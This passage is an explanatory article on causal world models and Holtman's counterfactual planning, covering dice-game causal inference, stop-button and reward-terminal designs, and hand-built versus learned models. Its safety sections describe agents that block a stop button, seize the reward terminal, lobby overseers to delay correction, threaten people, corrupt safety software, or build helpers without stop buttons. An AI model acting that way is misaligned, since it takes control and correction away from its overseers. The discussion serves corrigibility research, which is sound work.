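# Hand-coded and learned causal world models for planning agents, and what each allows a safety analysis to show

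## What is a causal world model, and how does an agent plan with one?

A world model is a mathematical model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to an agent's actions. A planning agent uses one to decide what to do. It predicts the probable outcome of each available course of action, scores how good each outcome would be, and carries out the course with the highest score. A chess program that looks several moves ahead is a familiar example.

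People can write the model by hand, as they can write down the rules of chess, or a learning system can fit it to recorded experience, as is usual when nobody knows the rules. Designers can also write some parts by hand and have the system learn the rest. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) gives an example of each of the first two approaches. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, plans with rules that its programmers gave it, while Dyna, a design from 1991, learns how its environment behaves.

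The choice of model matters for safety because some safety proposals require more than good forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes that an agent compute the best action in a deliberately altered model and then perform that action in the real world. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving.) Altering a model this way requires knowing what its parts represent. The altered model must also still correctly predict what actions cause, and a model that can do this is a causal world model.

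### The dice game

Holtman explains the idea with a dice game. A player throws a green die and a red die, and the score S is the sum of the green number X and the red number Y. The model is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows from X to S and from Y to S. Each node also has a function. The function for each die gives probability 1/6 to each number from 1 to 6, and the function for the score adds X and Y. Stating what each variable refers to makes the diagram a model of this particular game. For example, X is the number that a person would read off the green die.

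The diagram can be read as describing a simulator. Each run picks X and Y at random, then follows the arrows to S and sets it to their sum. P(S=12) is the probability that the next run gives S=12.

Formally the diagram is a Bayesian network: a graph whose arrows never form a loop, plus a probability table for each node given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The network encodes a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values, and it does so as a product with one factor per node:

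P(x, y, s) = P(x) · P(y) · P(s | x, y)

Here P(x) is the probability that the green die shows x, and likewise for the others; the vertical bar means "given". The last factor is 1 when s is the sum of x and y, and 0 otherwise. So the probability of two ones and a score of 12 is 1/6 · 1/6 · 0 = 0. P(S=12) is the sum of the product over all 36 pairs of throws. Only the double six contributes, so P(S=12) = 1/36.

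In this model, the lack of an arrow between X and Y means that knowing one die's result doesn't help you predict the other's. Such independence assumptions keep the model small. A full table for this game would need 396 entries (six green results × six red results × eleven scores), and the network replaces it with two short functions.

### Seeing a score and setting one

Putting a 6 on every side of the red die changes the diagram in only one place, where the constant 6 replaces the function above Y. Holtman labels the original diagram f, for factual, and the new one c, for counterfactual, and adds these labels to the variables. The average score rises from 7 in f to 9.5 in c, and P(S_c=12) is 1/6.

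The edit is an intervention, which is the middle level of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) calls the three levels association, intervention and counterfactuals, and ties them to seeing, doing and imagining. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A shop may learn from its sales records that people who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss (seeing), but it cannot work out from those records alone what would happen if it doubled the price (doing).

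The difference between observing a value and setting it is clearest for the score, S. Suppose a friend throws the dice out of sight and truthfully reports a 12. The red die must then show a 6. If the friend instead ignores the dice and just writes 12 on the score sheet, the probability that the red die shows a 6 is still 1/6. Pearl writes this second case as do(S=12), meaning that someone sets S from outside. This cuts the arrows into S, so the number on the sheet gives no information about the dice. For the red die, Y, observing and setting give the same answer. A total of 12 has probability 1/6 whether we see a red 6 or place one, because Y has no incoming arrows to cut.

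The arrows in a Bayesian network do not have to point from cause to effect. For example, a network containing only the red die Y and the score S can have its arrow drawn backwards, from S to Y, with one table for how often each score occurs and another for the red number given the score. Multiplying the two tables gives exactly the same joint distribution as before, so the backwards network summarizes recorded games correctly. But it gives the wrong result for do(S=12). It implies that the red die must show a 6, when writing 12 on a score sheet would not change the die. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) makes the general point that many graphs can represent one distribution (graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent), and that the arrows count as causal only with respect to interventions.

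A causal model is a network whose graph remains correct under every possible intervention, on any set of variables, according to the definition in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). Each variable that is set takes its new value, and every other variable keeps its old probability table given its parents. Local edits are safe because those other tables don't change. If someone sets the red die, for example, the green die and the rule for adding still work as before. The paper also allows interventions that replace a variable's table without forcing a value, such as loading the red die. The new table can have new parents, so rigging the red die to copy the green one adds an arrow from the green die to the red one.

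Pearl says that this second kind of knowledge comes from experiments or from a causal graph that someone already has reason to believe, and that AI planners get it by trying out their own actions. Passive observation alone will not provide it, however much data there is.

### The same throw in two worlds

Holtman illustrates the notation with P(S_c > S_f) = 5/6, which compares the two games. The green die adds the same amount in both games, so the altered game has the higher total whenever the ordinary red die shows less than 6.

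But "the same amount" is an assumption. If the player throws the green die afresh in each game, a 1 in the altered game may be compared with a 6 in the ordinary one. The altered game then scores higher in 160 of the 216 combinations of two green throws and one red, so the probability is 20/27, or about 0.74 instead of 0.83. Another possible link is that the green die always shows opposite faces in the two games, so that a 2 in one goes with a 5 in the other. The probability would then be 2/3. In all of these versions, each game taken alone matches its diagram exactly.

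This is Pearl's third level. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional questions, which typically look forward, from counterfactual ones, which ask how a case that has already happened would otherwise have gone. Answering counterfactual questions in general requires a structural causal model, in which all the chance sits in background variables and fixed functions determine everything else. Hammond and colleagues set out the procedure in three steps, which the dice game can illustrate. Suppose the ordinary game ended with a score of 4.

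1. Use the evidence to update the background. The throws were 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1, so the green die showed 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability.
2. Apply the intervention, and set the red die to 6.
3. Predict. The score would have been 7, 8 or 9, each with probability 1/3.

With a fresh green throw the first step would teach us nothing, and every score from 7 to 12 would be equally likely.

Appendix A of Holtman's paper does not supply the missing assumption that X_c = X_f. It defines every random variable as a function on a single shared set of possible outcomes, so X_f and X_c both have a value in every outcome, and P(S_c > S_f) is a meaningful expression. But the equations that come with a diagram constrain only that diagram's variables, so the definitions as written are compatible with 5/6, 20/27 and 2/3. Adding the line X_c = X_f would fix this, and Holtman surely intended it, because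 the paper presents its system as mathematically the same as Pearl's. Dawid and Musio (2021) explain in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* that in Pearl's approach the background variable has the same value in the actual and the imagined world.

The convention is harmless for dice, but in other cases it can determine the answer, and no experiment can check it. In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, De Lara (2025) constructs two models of a drug trial that agree on every observation and on the average effect of every dose. Alice took a dose of 4 and scored 5 on a health scale. Had she taken 6, her score would have been about 6.9 under one model and about 12.6 under the other. The first model assumes that patients who do badly on one dose also do badly on the other, while the second assumes that they do well on the other. Dawid and Musio write that which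 features the real and imagined worlds share is "a matter of imagination rather than science". In their example, American states sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs of smoking. The result depends on whether people would have lived longer, or just as long in better health, if the companies had published what they knew.

An agent deciding what to do next can mostly avoid this problem, because its questions are about the future. Counterfactual planning can avoid it too, despite its name. Holtman computes an agent's expected utility from the variables of one diagram at a time, and the calculation never uses a link between two worlds.

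### Planning as a search through policies

The standard model for a planning agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function S(s', s, a) gives the probability that the environment moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. (S stood for the score in the dice game, but from here on it means the transition function.) The reward function R assigns a number to what happens at each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

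*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws such a process as a causal graph with square nodes for decisions and diamond nodes for rewards. Arrows into a square show what the agent can see when it decides, and all other arrows show causal influence. A transition probability belongs to Pearl's second level, intervention, because the agent observes the state and sets the action.

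A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its expected utility is the discounted sum of rewards, averaged over everything that might happen, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state. Holtman defines the optimal policy almost as a procedure. For every trial policy, one copies the diagram, replaces each decision with an ordinary node that follows that policy, and computes the expected utility of the copy. The policy with the highest expected utility is optimal.

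A variation on the dice game is small enough to solve by hand. The player throws the green die, looks at it, and then either stops with that number as the score or throws the red die and takes the red number instead. With six states and two actions, there are 64 policies. Always stopping averages 3.5, and so does always throwing the red die. The best policy is to stop on 4, 5 or 6 and throw otherwise, which averages 4.25.

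If the planner is given the altered model, in which the red die always shows 6, the same search returns a different policy, which is to throw on anything below 6. This policy earns 6 every time in the model but averages at most 3.92 in the ordinary game. "Optimal" therefore means optimal in the model. If the model is wrong by accident, the result is a planning error. Counterfactual planning deliberately uses this difference between model and reality by having the agent act in one world (Holtman's "learning world") and compute its plan in another (the "planning world").

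Real problems have too many possible policies to try them all. A hundred states with two actions each give about 10^30 policies. Dynamic programming avoids trying each one by calculating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) notes that this method is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy. For larger problems, planners use approximations, which Holtman's definitions allow.

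All these methods need a model, which *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) defines as access to the environment's dynamics for any state and action, in any order. A planner can use the model to try a disastrous action repeatedly without real consequences, whereas an agent without one has to act in the real environment, where it cannot undo its actions.

The search works the same way whether the model is hand-coded or learned. Everitt and colleagues distinguish a known process, where the agent has the transition and reward functions from the start, from an unknown one, where it has to infer them from experience. Holtman writes L for a learned approximation of the transition function S, and the planner uses L wherever it would have used S. A system may also do all its learning before deployment and then plan with a fixed model. An agent's initial world model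 is the one it has when someone switches it on, before it learns anything in deployment.

### A theory of the world or an instruction to builders

Suppose someone plays the original dice game, throws two ones and writes down a score of 12. Holtman points out that this observation refutes the diagram if the diagram is a theory about how the game goes. If the diagram is instead a specification of the game, it still holds and the player has made a mistake.

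A model can either specify how a system should behave or describe how it does behave. Edward A. Lee, writing in Communications of the ACM, recalls programming robots that moved blood samples through a hospital laboratory in 1978. He set the timing by counting processor instructions, and if the chip had overheated and mistimed one, the chip would have been at fault. Modern processors are so complicated that programmers have to model the timing they observe, and if the model does not match the processor, the model is at fault. Lee adds that scientists and engineers often do not know whether they are specifying a system or describing one.

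A model of an agent in its environment usually contains both a theory and a specification. The transition function is a theory, so data can count against it. Holtman suggests, for example, testing whether L reaches some minimum score on a benchmark that compares it with S, though in a complex environment such a test will always leave some combinations of state and action untried. The policy is a specification of what the builders must make the agent's computer output for each input. People often object that such diagrams treat the policy as a fixed mathematical object when a real machine might rewrite its own program. This would make the diagram a poor theory of the machine, but as a specification it requires the builders to prevent such rewriting. Whether they have succeeded is a question about their hardware and software.

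The altered dice game, in which every side of the red die is a 6, shows why the difference matters for planning. A single throw of a red 2 refutes it as a theory of the ordinary game. But that throw doesn't count against it as a specification of the model that a planner should use, because there we need to check whether the planner's model has a 6 on every side of the red die.

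## What does counterfactual planning need from the model?

Holtman specifies a counterfactual planner with two diagrams, one of the learning world, which for a deployed agent is the real world, and one of the planning world. An agent definition connects them by stating which real action follows from the plan. Everitt and colleagues draw a whole agent in one diagram, which does not show what the learning system contributes. A second diagram shows that contribution and lets designers change the planning world while the agent keeps learning about the real one.

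### From a record to an action

Take an agent that runs a paperclip factory. At every time step it does the following.

1. It adds its latest observation to a record o. Each entry lists a state, the action the agent took there, and the state that followed.
2. A learning system 𝓛 turns the record into a predictor, L = 𝓛(o). L is the agent's approximation of the true transition function S.
3. The computer builds a planning world that starts in the current state, uses L to move from each state to the next, and scores each step with a reward function R.
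4. A search finds the policy with the highest expected utility in this planning world.
5. The agent performs, in the learning world, the action that this policy assigns to the current state.

The agent's policy is π(o, s) = π_p(s), where π_p is the best policy in the planning world p. Because π depends on the record o as well as the state s, the agent may act differently in the same state once it has learned more. At the next time step, the computer builds a new planning world from the new state and the longer record. Holtman calls this the factual planning agent because its planning world forecasts the real future as well as L allows.

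The initial record o_0 may already hold many observations from earlier training, in the same environment or in a simulator. If the agent learns nothing after deployment, it always plans with L = 𝓛(o_0), so its world model never changes. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a typical deployment in which engineers train an agent in simulation until it is competent, then copy its memory into a physical machine. Many designers switch learning off at that point, for efficiency or to satisfy regulators.

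Holtman asks for a "reasonable" learner, one for which L ≈ S from some time t_p onwards, because a perfect learner, for which L = S from then on, is possible in toy worlds but generally impossible in complicated ones. Here ≈ means "close enough for this application", which the designer has to define. The comparison between L and S covers every combination of state and action, including those that never occurred in the record. It doesn't use reward, so it measures the accuracy of the forecasts separately from how well the agent achieves its goals.

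Real agents observe the world only through sensors, and the states in their planning worlds may look nothing like real states. For these agents, Holtman requires the model's predicted sensor readings to roughly match the real ones for every state and action, both now and one step later. A model that meets this requirement has correct symbol grounding for its sensors and actions, which means that the numbers in it stand for the right readings and commands. The rest of the model may remain almost a black box.

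### A short horizon

The simplest change to the planning world is to end it after N steps, although the agent will go on acting indefinitely. Suppose installing a new machine reduces production by 10 paperclips, and the machine then makes one extra paperclip per step. An agent that plans eight steps ahead calculates a net loss and does not install the machine. It will not install it later either, because at every step it still plans only eight steps ahead.

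Overseers of such an agent don't have to look for schemes whose rewards arrive after more than N steps, and a mistake in R about the distant future does no immediate damage. In *Graphical world models counterfactuals and machine learning*, a post that accompanies the paper, Holtman calls these benefits "somewhat underwhelming". The design still illustrates how even a small alteration depends on the kind of model. Cutting off late rewards requires knowing when each reward arrives. A Q-learner, a common type of agent that plans without a world model, stores only the total future reward for each action in each state, so nobody can subtract the late rewards. Holtman writes that a Q-learner would need changes deep inside its learning system, whereas an agent with a separate model can apply the cut easily.

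A reader of the post asked about planners that choose among large actions, such as "go to the store", with no fixed time step. Holtman replied that the learning system would then have to estimate how long each action takes, as well as where it leads and how much reward it brings. Without duration estimates, the system could not support a short horizon. Holtman expects durations to be fairly easy to learn, since the record can include time stamps.

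### A stop button that does nothing in the planning world

For a stop button, Holtman gives the real agent a "go" mode, in which it follows its plan, and a "stop" mode, in which it does nothing at every later step. The mode switches to "stop" when someone presses the button, when a time limit is reached, or when the expected utility that the agent computes in its planning world exceeds an upper limit, U_max. Holtman treats that utility as a measure of the agent's power and uses the limit to catch a sudden rise.

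The planning world has no mode. It is the same one the factual agent uses, and it is counterfactual only because the real agent can now stop, which the agent in the planning world cannot do.

In an invented example, the factory makes 10 paperclips a step and the discount factor is 0.9, so running forever is worth 100. Someone will press the button after the first step unless the agent spends that step blocking it instead of making paperclips. A planner whose model includes the mode assigns a value of 10 to allowing the press and 90 to blocking it, so it blocks the button. In Holtman's planning world, a press changes nothing, so allowing it is worth 100 and blocking it is worth 90. The agent therefore makes paperclips in the first step, and the real agent stops when someone then presses the button.

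L may predict the button press accurately, but the agent lacks a direct incentive, meaning a reason to influence the button because the reward in the planning world depends on it. Hiding the button would be different, because a curious agent would probably discover it, and safety would then depend on what the agent did next.

Only the agent in the planning world maximizes R, while the real machine outputs whatever action the planning world's policy prescribes. Holtman uses this distinction between two agents to answer the objection that an intelligent agent would notice how much reward it loses because of the button and would remove the button. The answer relies on reading the diagrams as a specification, so people are protected only if the builders' machine meets that specification.

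The design also gives the agent no reason to protect the button. In the example, the agent leaves the button unblocked only because blocking it would lose 10 paperclips. If blocking lost none, both plans would be worth 100 and the search would have to break the tie. Holtman's earlier *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) discusses a related weakness. Its correction to the reward does not cancel any separate incentive in the reward function to press or disable the button. The paper proposes building the agent and the button so that either act would use up substantial resources.

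### A terminal for changing the reward

People are unlikely to write a good reward function on the first attempt, so Holtman's third design lets the agent's owners send it a better one while it runs. They might start by rewarding the number of smiling people, discover that the agent has found a loophole, and send a version that doesn't count people on smile-inducing drugs.

The diagram splits the state into two nodes. I_t is the signal that reaches the agent's computer from the terminal at step t, and X_t is everything else, including the terminal's metal and wiring. The signal is a reward function, which the agent applies to the change from X_t to X_{t+1} to get the reward for that step. The agent keeps a separate record for each node and learns a separate predictor from each record.

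Suppose the planning world copies this arrangement accurately and the agent has two possible actions. One makes 10 paperclips and leaves the terminal alone. The other makes none, but enters a new reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at every step. The first row of the table gives the value of each choice over two steps, with a discount factor of 0.9 and paperclip production in the second step.

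| Planning world | Make paperclips first | Enter the new reward first |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 0 + 0.9 × 10^10000 |
| Rerouted | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

In the faithful planning world, the agent takes over the terminal. If people guarded it and the agent estimated only a 1% chance of defeating them, the expected value of trying would still be about 10^9998, so the agent would start the fight.

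Holtman fixes this by moving the arrows that carry the reward function. Every reward node now uses I_0, the function in force when the plan begins, instead of the signal at its own step. Holtman also deletes the arrows from the signals to the agent's decisions. Entering the new function still changes the later signals in the planning world, but no reward depends on them, so the action wastes a step (second row of the table). The designer can remove the later signals and their predictor without changing the agent's behavior.

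The owners keep control because the computer builds a new planning world at every step. When they send a new reward function, it becomes I_0 in the next planning world, and the agent begins to follow it. But the agent never prepares for the change. Holtman shows this drawback in a simulated car factory, using an earlier design that behaves identically but relies on a correction to the reward. The people switch the reward from petrol to electric cars just after the agent's sixth action, unless the agent lobbies them to wait. In one run, the agent uses that sixth action to build extra machinery for petrol cars, which it then never uses. An agent without the correction doesn't build this machinery, but it spends most of the time before the switch lobbying for a delay.

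The corrected agent also skips maintenance on its electric-car machinery, because its current reward favors petrol cars. Holtman fixes this by adding a penalty for losing the ability to make electric cars.

### What the alterations demand

All three designs choose an action by comparing what L predicts for different actions, so L's predictions must depend on the action. If L predicted the same outcome for making paperclips and for entering a new reward, the search would have no basis for choosing between them, wherever the designer drew the arrows. A predictor that ignores the action can still match past data, so a good fit to that data does not show that L meets this requirement.

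The alterations can also put the planner in situations that the real agent never experiences. After a press, the agent in the planning world keeps working, while the real agent does nothing. The real agent's records after a press therefore show only the effects of doing nothing, so L has to infer from other evidence what would happen if the agent continued.

Holtman discusses the same difficulty for an oracle, a system that only answers questions. To discourage self-fulfilling predictions, this oracle plans in a world where its readers always see a blank screen. The real screen always shows an answer, so the record contains no blank screens to learn from. An earlier oracle design by other researchers solves this by randomly withholding some answers. Holtman suggests that a more sophisticated learner could also use occasions when people read an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer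 told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

Counterfactual planning needs a model with a separate node or signal for anything the designer wants to reroute. The terminal design works because the reward function arrives through known inputs to the agent's computer, so the designer can give it a node and move the arrows. If a learned state mixed the reward function with everything else, the designer would have no separate arrow to move. Many things that designers might like an agent to ignore have no such input. For example, Holtman points out that nobody can build a sensor that unambiguously detects when an agent is manipulating people.

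Changing one part of the model must also leave the other parts correct. In the car factory the agent always obeys the terminal, so petrol cars follow a petrol signal and electric cars follow an electric one. A learner could fit this record by predicting the factory's output from the signal and ignoring the agent's action. Its forecasts would be accurate until someone rerouted the arrows. The planner would then pursue the petrol reward throughout, while L predicted that the factory would switch to electric cars as soon as people changed the signal, whatever the agent did. The agent would again have an incentive to delay that change.

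Holtman's 2020 design prevents this shortcut by withholding the signal from the predictor that models the rest of the world. But the physical terminal is part of the rest of the world, and a learner might pick up the same clue from it. The designer still needs L to be right about what each action causes, which is the property that makes local edits safe in a causal model.

### Averages instead of individual cases

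None of this requires Pearl's third level, which asks how a particular case would have gone if something had been different. Each change produces a single altered diagram. Ending the diagram after N steps leaves the earlier steps as they were. Leaving out the mode makes the planned agent choose its actions without regard to it. Rerouting the reward gives the reward node a new parent, which Hammond and colleagues allow as a kind of intervention.

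The planner does compare policies, but it compares only their averages. For two policies a and b with utilities U_a and U_b,

E(U_a − U_b) = E(U_a) − E(U_b),

and this holds however chance events under one policy relate to chance events under the other. The dice game gives an example. The altered game scores 2.5 points more than the ordinary one on average, whether the two games share the green throw, use separate throws or show opposite faces. The probability that the altered game wins took a different value in each of these cases.

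Comparing individual cases takes additional theory. *Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2025) introduces diagrams that represent several worlds together and extends Pearl's rules for interventions to counterfactual quantities. A designer might need such tools for a reward function that penalized leaving a particular person worse off than they would otherwise have been, but does not need them for the short horizon, the stop button or the terminal.

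### Why the initial model matters

Some guarantees hold even when L is useless. Holtman proves that the agent with the terminal chooses the same actions regardless of who or what controls the terminal's future signal. The agent's computer has this property as soon as someone switches it on, even if its predictors start out as random functions, because the property depends only on how the computer sets up its calculation. A guarantee that a robot will never break a vase does require an accurate L, because the robot has to predict which movements break vases.

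The guarantee covers only the signal. The stop button is part of the environment's state, so L determines what happens in the planning world when someone presses it. If L equals S, the agent has no direct incentive to interfere with the button. In Holtman's example of an error that restores the incentive, L wrongly predicts that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy the paperclip factory. The design still leaves the mode out of the planning world, but a press now ends production there, so the agent has a reason to prevent it.

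Holtman calls this a large and specific mistake, and considers such mistakes very unlikely in a good learning system. But the earlier paperclip example suggests that the mistake need not be large. Let e be the probability that L gives to an explosion after a press. Letting the press happen is worth 100 − 90e and blocking the button is worth 90, so the agent blocks it if e is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. If blocking reduced output by one paperclip instead of ten, any e above about 1.1% would be enough. An average over thousands of predictions could easily hide an error of that size, so a test of L ≈ S for this purpose should specifically check L's predictions after a press.

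A subtler error is that L might come to contain a copy of the agent's decision-making, perhaps because the agent has read its own design documents. Suppose L predicts that the environment will respond half the time to the planned action and half the time to whatever the copy would do. The copy stops after the button is pressed, so a press reduces production in the planning world, and the agent again has an incentive to keep the button from being pressed. Holtman thinks this error is very unlikely too.

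L must therefore be close to S from the start. Holtman's definition of a reasonable learner requires accuracy only after some time t_p, and an agent can do harm before then. Later learning may not correct the model either. An agent that wrongly expects a button press to cause an explosion will try to prevent every press. If it succeeds, it never observes a press without an explosion, so it never corrects the error. Its designers can avoid this by including presses from a simulator or from tests on a real button in the initial record o_0. Holtman concludes that the agent should start with 𝓛(o_0) ≈ S and should be unlikely to make large mistakes later.

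### Incentives and failures that remain

Making L more accurate removes imaginary explosives, but it can also reveal to the planner how people respond to threats. Holtman imagines an agent that considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. If L predicts human behavior correctly, it will predict that the threat works better when people cannot reach the stop button. Blocking the button then helps the agent coerce people, even though pressing it still does nothing in the planning world. Holtman calls this an indirect incentive. It disappears if the planner predicts that human overseers will always reach the button before the agent can block it. If the planner finds a plan that is likely to block the button in time, the limit on expected utility may stop the agent before it succeeds, but Holtman concedes that it may not.

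People in the planning world may also act against an agent that ignores them. In another of Holtman's simulations, they notice that changing the reward has no effect, and after three more steps of unwanted petrol cars they disable the petrol-car machinery by force. Because lobbying can delay this, the real agent lobbies as well at some levels of lobbying power, but not at higher levels.

The terminal's parts also create indirect incentives, because a paperclip maker can use them as scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby. Designers have to make these arrangements in the real world and rely on L to carry them over into the planning world.

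Learning can fail in ways that nobody thought to test for. In one of Holtman's thought experiments, an alarm protects the building that houses the agent's computer, and the reward function penalizes setting it off. The agent paints pink polka dots on a robot. L has no record of dotted robots near the alarm and gives only a 0.027% chance per step that one will set it off. The agent therefore sends the robot into the building to feed false production figures to the agent's computer, and the robot corrupts the safety software in the process. Holtman calls this sequence unlikely, since a normal learner would revise its estimate once the alarm sounded. It is harder to estimate the risk that the agent speeds up production in a way that makes the factory explode 20 minutes later.

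Exploration can also cause accidents. Random actions help L learn what different actions do, which is the first thing the planner needs from it, but a random movement may damage a safety mechanism. Holtman would suspend random actions whenever something enters a protected zone around the computer, but accepts that no technique reduces these risks to zero in a complex environment, and recommends several independent safety mechanisms so that they are unlikely to fail together.

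Finally, an agent can build another agent to help it. The helper probably won't have a stop button, since adding one earns no reward in the planning world. The limit on expected utility gives some protection, because the prospect of a powerful helper should raise expected utility above U_max before the helper is finished. But the agent uses L to compute expected utility, so if L underestimates how much the helper will achieve, the limit may take effect only once the helper is running. It will then stop the agent but not the helper. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such sub-agents as unsolved.

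## What do you get from a model written out as explicit rules?

Counterfactual planning works best when the agent starts with an accurate model that has a separate part for everything its designers want to alter. The most direct way to get such a model is to write it as a computer program, a list of actions and their effects, or a Bayesian network. People used to write these models entirely by hand, but language models can now do much of the writing, usually as code.

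### Rules for games and for planners

For a board game, the written model can be exactly right. The rules of chess are a specification, so AlphaZero's programmers in 2017 could copy all of them, and no later game can prove them wrong. The program had to learn only which positions are good. (AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learns its own model of the game.)

Outside games, the person writing the model has to decide what matters. One common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), expresses each action through its preconditions and effects (*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, 2024). In the paperclip factory, the action "install machine" might require a machine in the warehouse and a free bay on the factory floor. Its effects are that the machine is in the bay, the warehouse no longer holds it, and the bay is no longer free. A planner looks for a sequence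 of such actions that leads to the goal.

In the model, anything that an action's listed effects leave out stays the same. This makes each action easy to write and check, but every omission is then a prediction that nothing changes. If installing the machine also blocks the corridor to the stop button, and the author didn't think of that, the planner will predict a clear corridor.

### A network built from two doctors' knowledge

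Where outcomes are uncertain, the rules need probabilities, and sometimes only experts can supply them. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes a Bayesian network for cancer of the esophagus, which researchers at Utrecht University developed with two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute to help doctors choose a treatment for each patient. The full network has over 70 variables and more than 4,000 probabilities. The part that works out the cancer's stage, or how far it has advanced, has 40 variables and about 1,000 probabilities.

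The variables and arrows came from eleven interviews of two to four hours each. The researchers asked what could cause a given effect and what signs a given cause could produce, and they drew each arrow from cause to effect.

The numbers were harder to get. The hospital treats only about 80 such patients a year, too few to estimate a thousand probabilities from. Published studies often reported the wrong quantity. A study might report that 70% of patients with this cancer smoke, when the network required the chance that a smoker develops it.

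The probabilities therefore had to come from the two doctors. They disliked marking their estimates on a bare line, and they found it hard to imagine a hundred patients with the same rare combination of features. After more than a year of unsuccessful attempts, the researchers wrote out each question in words, such as how likely a tumor of a certain shape and length is to have reached one layer of the wall and gone no further. The doctors answered on a scale marked with both percentages and words like "probable" and "fifty-fifty". *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) reports that this method produced 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. At that rate, a thousand probabilities take the doctors about six hours, although the researchers also spent about ten hours preparing each two-hour interview.

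The team then tested the network on 156 patients whose stage the hospital had recorded. They entered each patient's test results and compared the network's most likely stage with the recorded one. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues report in *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Model for Staging of Oesophageal Carcinoma* that the two agreed for only 80 patients, or 51%.

Some of the errors came from the records. The doctors acknowledged that the recorded stage was wrong for 10 patients. Other records combined test findings from before surgery with a stage that surgeons established during surgery. Many records listed the cancer's spread to lymph nodes in the neck but not the test that showed it. The researchers entered only test results, so the network never received this information. The network itself also lacked two variables, both for tests of lymph nodes near an artery in the abdomen.

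After the researchers corrected the records, entered the missing facts and allowed for the missing variables, the network's stage matched the recorded one for 134 patients (86%). They warn that this figure is probably slightly too high, because they entered the extra facts as certain even though the tests behind them can be wrong. They also measured the improvement on the same patients whose cases had revealed the faults, so new patients would give a fairer test.

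A network can pass such a test and still depend heavily on rough numbers. In *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, van der Gaag and Renooij (2013) varied each of the 932 probabilities in a later version. Before they entered any patient data, 206 of them affected the predicted stage, and for some patients as many as 826 did. One of these probabilities, set at 7% in the network, is the chance that an ultrasound scan shows cancer in the neck when there is none. For one patient, a small change in this number would matter about nine times as much if it were 2% instead of 7%.

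The doctors had rounded most of their answers to the nearest 5%, and their scale had little room for values close to 0 or 1. That may be good enough for finding the most likely stage, but a planner can need much more precise numbers. With the stop button, an error of little more than 1% could change the agent's plan.

A score of 86% also doesn't show that the arrows point the right way. The researchers predicted the stage from observed test results, and any Markov-equivalent network with the same joint distribution would have given the same answers, even with some arrows reversed. To choose a treatment, the network would have to predict what each treatment causes. About 30 of its variables serve that purpose, but the team had not yet tested them when it reported these results.

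Experts can check a network's structure more directly. *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa* describes a network that implies more than 8,000 independences between its variables. The researchers picked 34, favoring ones that looked surprising, and asked new experts whether they believed them. This check can expose a missing arrow, but it cannot show which way an arrow points when both directions give Markov-equivalent graphs. The direction still depends on answers to questions like "What could cause this effect?"

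### Changing one rule at a time

Explicit rules suit counterfactual planning because every variable has a name and people can change one rule without touching the others. For example, a programmer can reroute the reward in the terminal design by changing one line so that the program computes every step's reward from the signal at step 0.

The esophagus network allows the same kind of edit. One of its arrows runs from cancer in the lungs to the result of a chest X-ray. Cutting that arrow and setting the result by hand leaves the probability of cancer unchanged, as it should, just as writing 12 on the score sheet left the dice unchanged.

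Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, applies the idea to a company whose AI deals with customers. An AI that predicts profits accurately may learn which customers complain to the regulator and treat only those customers well, because it treats fines as just another cost. If the designers remove the regulator from its model, the AI no longer accounts for fines and has no reason to single those customers out. Holtman writes that designers can often meet a demand for such a deliberately incorrect model by building it by hand. In a neural network, a fact like "the floor is made of wood" is spread across a huge set of numbers, and when the paper was written, nobody knew how to edit them reliably.

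Holtman also concedes the main drawback of hand-built models, which is that learned ones massively outperform them in a growing number of applications. A hand-built model is easy to edit only where its author included the right things, because designers cannot cut the link between the reward and a variable that isn't in the model. Editing one rule doesn't fix an error in another. A clear name can also hide a mismatch between a variable and what it names, as it did when the hospital's records mixed facts with test findings. If a variable named "button pressed" takes its value from the wrong sensor, editing it will not change how the agent treats the real button.

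### Programs that language models write

WorldCoder (2024) is an agent that uses a language model to write its world model in Python. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the program contains a transition function and a reward function, which the agent can run without calling the language model again. WorldCoder's developers tested it on two simple grid worlds.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) extended the approach to two-player games, including games with chance and hidden information.

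1. The agent plays a few games with random moves and records them. In the experiments it had five recorded games.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the recorded games and the rules in plain English. It writes a program with functions for the legal moves, the next state, what each player sees, the probabilities of chance events, and the rewards.
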